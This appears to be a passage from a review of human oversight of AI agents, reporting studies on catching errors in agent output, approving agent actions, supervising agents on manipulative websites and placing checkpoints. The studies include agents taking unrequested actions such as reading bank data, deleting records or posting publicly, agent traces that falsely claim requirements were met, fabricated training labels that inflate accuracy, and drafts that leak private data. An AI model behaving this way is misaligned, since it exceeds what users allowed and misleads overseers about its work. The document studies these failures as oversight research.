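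Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and correct the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Of the 178 messages participants wrote to the model, 169 gave an instruction, such as splitting a step, and nine described a problem for the model to solve.

A correct instruction can still produce a bad plan. In a separate test without users, He, Kim and colleagues damaged sound plans and told a model how to repair them. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. For repairs that added a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

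## How often people catch errors in finished work

Someone reviewing a finished result has more evidence than someone reviewing a plan, because they can inspect an answer, a file or a program, and usually a trace. Even so, in the main experiments where researchers knew which results were wrong, people missed roughly half of the errors or more.

### Three ways to summarise a run

After the observed sessions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two studies of finished answers. Participants imagined they had given Magentic-UI a web research question and left it to work, then decided whether its answer was correct.

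In the first of these studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged nine answers. Eight of them had taken part in the observed sessions, where people found the full trace long and repetitive. The researchers therefore prepared three shorter summaries by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary was a short written justification of the answer. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the screenshot behind it.
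- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or left unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
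| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary had its own three questions, two answered wrongly and one correctly, so the flowchart may have scored lowest because its two errors were harder to find.

Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers realised during the study that this was a fair answer to several questions, and they counted it as correct for those. In some of the successes, therefore, participants may have had well-founded doubts without identifying a particular mistake.

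People opened the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Some complained that the specification was disconnected from the agent's process. This may have helped them by making them go back to the evidence, which would also explain why they took longer.

On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the four displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

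### The new interface compared with the standard trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the specification and tested it with 12 new participants. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace.

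Each participant judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard trace and 77.1% with the new interface. These figures combine wrong answers that people rejected with correct answers that they accepted, but the separate counts can be calculated from the paper's results. Each interface received 48 judgements, so the two percentages mean 35 and 37 right judgements. With the standard trace, the confidence ratings for correct answers that people rejected have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. With the new interface there are no such ratings, so nobody rejected a correct answer. The number of wrong answers caught is therefore

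standard trace: 35 − 22 = 13 of 24

new interface: 37 − 24 = 13 of 24.

| Answer and judgement | Standard trace: count | Standard trace: mean confidence (1–7) | New interface: count | New interface: mean confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Correct, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Correct, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

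Weighting the confidence ratings and times by these counts gives the overall averages in the paper, which are 4.17 and 4.60 for confidence. So people caught 54% of the wrong answers with both interfaces, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. With only 24 wrong answers per interface, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in the catch rate, in either direction.

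People found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the uncertainty range for this difference includes zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one (3.64 against 5.05), and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the correct ones (4.82 against 4.71). The estimate is based on 11 missed errors per interface, and its uncertainty range only just excludes zero.

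Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false, so comparing the tick with the trace would not have exposed the error. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident".

### A coding agent with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a larger experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six short tasks that gym software might need to do, such as adding up members' charges. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure.

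Participants had to run a set of automatic checks, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. Both the correct program and the one with a hidden defect passed. When the program failed visibly, a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They submitted the program once it passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

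A silent defect counted as caught only if the participant fixed it. Participants caught 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three programs had done, and one said the result made them suspect "a trap". The first-round figure is therefore probably the better guide to how people check when nothing has recently gone wrong.

The catch rate varied even more between tasks:

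| What the program should do | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading in the file | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list by earliest request | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
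| Merge class tags, ignoring capital letters | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, because hardly anyone would have caught any if all six had been like the first.

More skilled programmers also caught more of the silent defects. The six beginners caught 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with catching more.

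### Where the checking broke down

The billing task shows why running a test is often not enough. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored both. With invented amounts, three possible tests give these totals:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
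| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test reveals the defect. The cancellation test is sensible and relevant to the task, but it would reassure someone that the code works. Someone who runs the last test still has to notice that $50 is the wrong total, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code could also reveal the defect, without any test.

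The researchers traced all 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects and recorded how far each person got. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

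In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more than the mandatory check. The largest group of misses came from people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test capital letters, tried some, and found the defect.

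A reminder to check would therefore have prevented few of these misses. People did extra checks in about 91% of attempts in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of attempts in the second round, up from 31% in the first. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically clear, but the increase in relevant testing was not.

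Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in the main part of their study, where the same 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent. The model was supposed to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to make up a substitute for this information from the same columns it then used to make predictions.

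Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one that predicted labels the agent had created from the same data, although the instructions had pointed out the gap in the data. For example, suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a likely leaver, then trains a model to predict leavers from their working hours. The model will be almost perfectly accurate because it reproduces the agent's rule, but it will have learned nothing about who actually leaves. Checking the accuracy score would therefore have made the work seem better than it was.

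### Catching a defect after a visible failure

The authors of the silent-defect experiment also wanted to know whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Each participant met the three kinds of program in the same order in both rounds, and the order varied between participants:

| Position of the silent defect within the round | People | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 |
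| Straight after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 |
| After the visible failure and then a correct program | 6 | 1 of 11 |

People may become more careful after they see a program fail, then relax again after a single success. Several participants said that a failure had made them more suspicious of later programs. The difference between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

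But the low figure comes from only six people, who may have differed from the others in some other way. The catch rate right after a failure was 50%, not far above the 39% for people who had not yet seen a failure in that round, so most of the contrast comes from those six people's poor results.

The result is also sensitive to a single answer. The paper gives an overall catch rate of 40% after a visible failure, which implies 14 catches in 35 attempts, but the catches in the two groups add up to 13. One more catch in the group of six would raise the p-value of a simple significance test from about 0.02 to about 0.14. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

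### Catch rates for other kinds of AI output

Three experiments on other kinds of AI output allow a rough comparison. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each received one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning left out a crucial step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

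| Work that people judged | Errors caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, standard trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% | 8% |
| Web research, new interface (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% | 0% |
| Code assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | 49% | 26% |
| Ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% |
| Reasoning with an omission (Park and colleagues) | 39% | 16% |
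| Reasoning with a contradiction (Park and colleagues) | 69% | 16% |
| Reasoning with an invented detail (Park and colleagues) | 66% | 16% |

Someone who guessed at random would have the same figure in both columns. All these groups did better than that, but the programmers did only slightly better.

One of the assertions tested a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. If one list contains 1, 1 and 2 and the other contains 1 and 4, the function should return a single 1. The faulty version of the assertion required two 1s. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this version recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised that it was right.

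Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Most people overlooked missing steps even when Park and colleagues asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. In the new-interface study, all 12 participants felt on at least one question that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, but they had no easy way to confirm this. One said they could check "certain facts" but not whether the search was complete.

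These catch rates come from experiments with far more errors than a good agent would make. If people reviewed 1,000 results with the standard Magentic-UI trace, and only 100 were wrong, the rates in the table imply that they would catch about 54 of the wrong results and miss 46. They would also reject about 75 correct results, so more than half of their rejections would be mistaken. That last estimate assumes people reject 8% of correct answers, a rate based on only two answers out of 24, and people might be more trusting if errors were rarer. Still, the example shows why review can take a lot of time and leave many errors in place.

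### Why a sensible process persuades people

In the study of the three summaries, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process as it did". Another said the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A reader can use general knowledge to judge whether the steps make sense, but has to open the sources to check whether the agent carried them out properly, as with the estimated aquarium prices.

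Even a very reliable agent can go wrong somewhere in a long series of sensible steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a reader approves of all ten steps, reviewing them has done little to show which ones went wrong. Reviewing the process is still useful because a strange process can reveal an error. Several participants found mistakes this way, including one who noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the question required.

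People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the new-interface study, nine of the 12 participants checked the parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and four compared the screenshots with the text. They often missed errors elsewhere.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check the answer themselves. They gave 125 people with a high-school education difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half the AI's answers were wrong, and each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation:

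| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This result does not support their conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Arguments for and against gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the gap of seven percentage points is small for groups of 25 people.

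How convincing the reasoning seemed mattered more. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI lacked, so they should sometimes have had good reason to overrule it. They agreed with the AI in 77% of their final decisions when they saw none of its reasoning, and in 81% when they saw a brief version of it. A longer version made almost no further difference.

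Park and colleagues found that people also noticed fewer errors when the AI's reasoning contained confident phrases such as "it is evident that". These phrases did not make people agree more with the conclusion or report more trust in the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. Trust was mostly related to whether people agreed with the AI's moral judgement.

### Confidence and other signs of a good check

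In the silent-defect experiment, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they caught and 4.12 for those they missed. Learning how their first programs had done did not noticeably improve the match between confidence and success. These results give little reason to expect that an agent could help by asking people how sure they are and suggesting another look when they are unsure.

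Kaufman and colleagues found the same pattern among programmers judging assertions, whose confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether they judged it correctly or not. Incomplete explanations raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25, but did not make judgements more accurate and may have made them less accurate.

People can feel confident after a poor check because their confidence reflects what they have looked at. Someone who has run the automatic checks and one example has seen only successes, and a case they haven't tested, such as a refund, gives them no reason to doubt the work.

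Users' trust in the agent is no better a guide to the quality of the work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the task less demanding, but their work was not rated more highly. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used Pista, a spreadsheet agent that lets users review each step. They trusted Pista more than the baseline agent and could explain its work in more detail, but they completed about the same share of the requirements (53% against 50%). One participant said that because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

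Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative than asking how confident they were. In the silent-defect experiment, thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's checks, since a person who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than a person who gave low ones. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught.

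Time was a stronger sign of whether participants caught the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the program. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they caught it, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good checks from bad ones.

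The programmers judging assertions didn't have to fix anything, so their times give a cleaner comparison. They took 123 seconds on average when they recognised a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they mistakenly accepted one. With sound assertions, they took about as long when they judged correctly (103 seconds) as when they judged incorrectly (108 seconds).

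## Experiments on allowing or denying single actions

Someone approving a single action has to decide whether it belongs to the job they gave the agent, which is a different judgement from checking a finished program for bugs. An agent can buy a $25 airport lounge pass without making any error, even if the job didn't call for one. In Yan's experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry, those who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the ones that didn't belong. People did no better when a model filtered the requests or when they could set rules in advance.

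### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Participants supervised an assistant through one scripted day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and leftover tasks in the evening. Eleven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the task called for, though most sounded helpful. For example, the assistant proposed reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget. Each description gave the data, recipient or amount involved, but nothing marked an action as outside the task.

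The three groups differed in how they gave permission:

- 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions one by one.
- 44 people decided only on actions that a model had flagged. Before the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had compared each action with the task. It let eight through and flagged ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule was "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

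| | Approve every action | Approve flagged actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, and those in the group with flagged actions allowed 96.9%. Yan reports that the rate was also high with standing rules, so the differences in blocking did not come from one group refusing more actions of every kind.

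Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 did not raise the share of overreach that people blocked. The share was about six percentage points lower, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. People in this group approved 46% of the overreach they saw, even though the model passed every case of overreach to a person and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of.

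People took about 12 seconds on average to decide on each flagged request, compared with 8 seconds per request when they saw everything. This doesn't prove that they took more care, because the eight actions the model had let through were mostly easy ones, such as adding a trip to the calendar. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether filtering prevents fatigue, because eighteen requests in under two and a half minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

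Based on Yan's figures, people who saw all 18 actions approved about 73% of their requests, and people who saw only flagged actions approved about 59%. The second group looks stricter only because the model had removed most of the requests that should have been approved.

### Which actions people let through

The average hides a large spread between the seven actions:

| Unrequested action | Approved, every action shown | Approved, flagged actions shown | Approved under an "ask" rule |
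|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% (31 of 31) |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% (17 of 23) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% (19 of 31) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% (17 of 29) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% (19 of 31) |
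| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% (15 of 31) |

Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. The call costs nothing and arguably helps with the trip, so many users would not consider it a mistake. Leaving it out does not change the order of the three groups. People asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the remaining overreach, compared with 60% for people with flagged actions and about 45% for people with standing rules.

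More surprisingly, when people saw every action, they allowed the permanent deletion of a work record exactly as often as a $12 insurance policy, which they could probably cancel. They refused the public post most often, with about four in five people denying it. The group had 34 people, so each percentage is rough, but these results don't suggest that people were especially strict with an action they couldn't undo.

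### Why standing rules blocked the least

In Yan's study, the group with standing rules blocked less overreach than the group that approved everything, even though rules ought to help by letting people think about what they want before they see a plausible request. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated the gap at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the group with flagged actions was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

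Most of the rules settled nothing in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and ten were "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The 245 cases of overreach in this group (seven for each person) then went as follows:

| Rule | Cases | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
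| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **245** | **148** | **97** |

Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, 133 ran because the participant had just approved them and 15 because of careless "do it automatically" rules.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. Banning all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride, while allowing all of it would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. The day's tasks never required access to private data in this sense, however, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and no useful action. Only ten people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of their 46 requests. If all 23 had chosen "never" instead, the group would have blocked 53% of its overreach, about as much as the group with flagged actions. Participants could not know this when they wrote the rules, and keeping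 the option open may have seemed sensible.

People also seemed reluctant to turn a clear preference into a rule. Before the day began, everyone answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases, a person in the rules group answered "never" to both examples or "automatically" to both, but only 11 of these became the matching rule. Later, 56 requests involved a kind of overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of them.

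People with "ask" rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Selection explains part of the difference. Anyone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could write a "never" rule and would then not be asked about it. In the other two groups, people with the same objection had to answer the request and could deny it.

However, selection cannot fully explain the difference. Even if people would have refused all 46 cases that their rules had already decided, the group would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Perhaps people who had just set up rules felt that the important protection was already in place and treated requests as a formality. The data cannot confirm this, and Yan does not claim to know the reason.

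The rules did not clearly save time either. The group's 381 requests took 3,415 seconds in all, or about 98 seconds per person, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the four rules. The writing time would matter less over a longer period, since people write the rules once. Yan had also predicted that the outcomes would match people's earlier preferences better under standing rules than with a model's flags, but they didn't. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, even though the group with rules had blocked less overreach.

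In a real product, even a "never" rule depends on software recognising what an action does. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort agents' tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation where users had banned a category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of other tools. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools it missed to 11%, but raised the share of other tools it blocked to 7%. The experiment with people used fixed categories checked by hand, so these errors did not affect its results.

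### How far the result carries

Yan's application randomly assigned the first wave of participants to groups, but Yan later recruited 19 more people for the standing-rules group alone, bringing it to 35. These late recruits may have differed from the other participants. Without them, the gaps are slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, so they did not create the result.

A more serious limit is that participants had nothing real at stake. They spent about 11 minutes on a simulation for a flat $10, and approving a $25 lounge pass cost them nothing. People might guard their own bank records more carefully, or less carefully on a busy day when no study is reminding them to think about permissions. The experiment had no ethics review because Yan had no access to an institutional board, but participants gave informed consent.

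Yan labelled an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, whatever the participant thought of it. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers and asked to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". A person who approved travel insurance may have forgotten that they never asked for it, or may have noticed and been glad of the suggestion. Both count as a failure to block overreach. The 60% figure therefore depends on both participants' attention and their preferences, and it doesn't show that people overlooked the other 40%.

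Professional users make a similar distinction. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer coding agents' requests, then surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission system should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Yan's prompts described what would happen, but people had to remember what they had asked for. Adding "you did not request this" might have produced quite different approval rates, but Yan's experiment did not test it.

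### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Sometimes an action does belong to the task, but the website presents it in a misleading way. A shop may pre-tick a box that shares the customer's data, or make an account seem necessary for a purchase. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern, and tested whether supervising an agent protects people from them.

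The sample was small, at 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, without knowing what the study was about. They watched recordings of the agent to avoid long waits. They approved what the agent was doing by letting the video continue, and objected by skipping the rest.

People avoided an average of 85% of the manipulations when they supervised the agent and 72% when they worked alone, with each of the 16 tasks given equal weight. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the risk in 14 of the tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two.

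How much of this improvement came from the supervision? In an earlier phase, Tang and colleagues had run Operator without a supervisor on the same websites. It avoided 11 of the manipulations without help. In the other five tasks, it stopped to ask the user. Splitting the results this way gives a different picture:

| Manipulation | Avoided, working alone | Avoided, supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
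| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| **Average of these five, where Operator asked** | **33%** | **54%** |
| **Average of the other 11** | **90%** | **98%** |

In the 11 tasks that Operator handled safely, a supervisor only had to leave it alone. If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, the safe outcomes in those tasks were due in large part to the agent. The other five tasks test the supervisor better, because the supervisor had to answer the agent's question or notice that something was wrong. Supervisors still fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

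In the registration task, 3 of the 12 people who supervised avoided creating an unnecessary account, compared with 4 of the 10 who did the task alone. The difference is far too small to show that supervision hurt, but the result does show that a pause helps little when the request seems normal. One participant explained that some websites require a login before anyone can post.

When supervision did help, people often didn't know what they had avoided. They tended to stop the task at the first sign of odd behaviour, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A manipulation succeeds only if the agent clicks to accept it, so someone who stops the agent before then avoids a hidden data-sharing clause even if they never learn it was there.

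People noticed slightly less manipulation while supervising the agent. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Many looked only at the product the agent had selected. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight described switching between reading its written plan and watching the browser.

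The avoidance rate doesn't capture the downside of stopping early, because it can count a cancelled purchase as a success even if the user wanted the product. Participants also lose nothing by skipping a recording, while someone who has waited ten minutes for an agent to fill a real shopping cart may be less willing to discard the work. Operator, as tested in 2025, was the most cautious of the six agents in the study. Four of the others never paused to ask, so a supervisor would have had to notice the problem unprompted.

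A later experiment on live websites suggests that catching a bad action in progress is the difficult part. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like one that needed a decision. This is consistent with the behavior of the supervisors who accepted the registration page as normal.

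### Sharing more data than the task needs

Permission to share information raises the same problem of what counts as an error, and one study let the participants decide. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message, such as an update for colleagues, and then showed them an agent's version, which always revealed something sensitive, like the user's financial difficulties or another job candidate's trauma. People chose between the two drafts before the survey had mentioned privacy, and afterwards they rated how harmful each disclosure was.

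By participants' own ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the drafts they had written. It rose to 38.4% when the researchers counted the agent's draft only for people who preferred it, and to 55.0% when they also counted it for people who said both drafts were good. These people did not want to share the information, at least once someone had pointed it out, but they had judged the drafts mainly on other qualities, such as tone. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, more discreet draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. The increase is partly due to the researchers picking agent messages that leaked information, but that choice does not explain why participants failed to notice the leaks.

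In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined requests for individual pieces of data. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant and analysed responses from 203. Each person answered 20 permission questions, and in five of these the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. For each item, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. On each question, they saw a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

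In this design, participants can err by sharing data that the task does not need (over-permission) or by withholding data that it does need (under-permission). Nearly all participants made both mistakes; only 3.0% never gave too much permission, and only 8.9% never gave too little. Nobody got every item right, and only 18.7% got at least 90% right. Wu and colleagues found over-permission substantially more common, with nine in ten participants making this mistake on at least 15.4% of the requests they encountered.

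The two mistakes involved different kinds of data. People shared the name of a workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the assistant didn't need it, perhaps because they were unsure what it was for. They withheld a social security number in 46.3% of cases and passport information in 54.0%, even though tasks like filing taxes or booking a flight can require these details. People evidently decided by how sensitive an item sounded, which protects the most dangerous data but is a poor way to tell whether a task needs it.

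Participants had also picked out the data they thought each task required, so Wu and colleagues could compare what people believed with what they then allowed:

| Data the assistant wanted | Participant thought it necessary | Participant thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 89% shared | 67% shared |
| Unnecessary | 78% shared | 38% shared |

People withheld 62% of the unnecessary data when they recognised it as unnecessary, but only about 22% when they did not. They still shared more than a third of the data they had judged unnecessary, and better explanations of what a task requires would not prevent those cases. Some people may not have minded sharing the item, as with the unrequested airport call.

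For data the tasks needed, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so about 45% of their answers would also settle future requests. In Yan's experiment, only 19% of the rules did. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but a rule about sharing film preferences with a film database is much easier to commit to than one about all private information. Yan similarly suggests a system that proposes narrow rules, such as rules for a single recipient, after a person has made the same decision several times.

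Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict what each person would allow, using that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It matched 85.1% of people's lasting decisions, but it would also have shared 15.2% of the items they wanted to withhold. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers kept only the model's most confident predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. The model was trained to predict the person's own answers, not what the task needed, so even a perfect version would share whatever that person tends to overshare.

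## When the agent should stop and ask

The approvals above mostly depend on what the agent is about to do, such as spending money or reading private data. An agent can also stop because of how far it has got in a task, at a checkpoint where it asks the person to confirm the work so far. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows if there are too few checkpoints, but with too many, the person might as well do the job alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where checkpoints would save the most time and tested the result with 48 people.

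### How people repair an agent's work

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks each: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task but saw the agent's work on the other four only after it had finished.

Most people dealt with mistakes in the same order. They first compared the final screenshot with what they had expected (confirm). If it looked wrong, they read the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnose). They then told the agent how to fix it (correct), and the agent repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). All 40 runs included the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. But two experienced Overcooked players jumped straight to the key moments, and in two of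 the invoice runs people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.

People often could not find the mistake just by reading the agent's list of actions. The most common error was a mismatch between the list and the screen. For example, the list showed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking an agent's work only at the end. Participants didn't like the idea of checking everything either, and one who imagined doing so said "I'd rather do it myself". Some agents let users take over at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look.

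### A model that places the checkpoints

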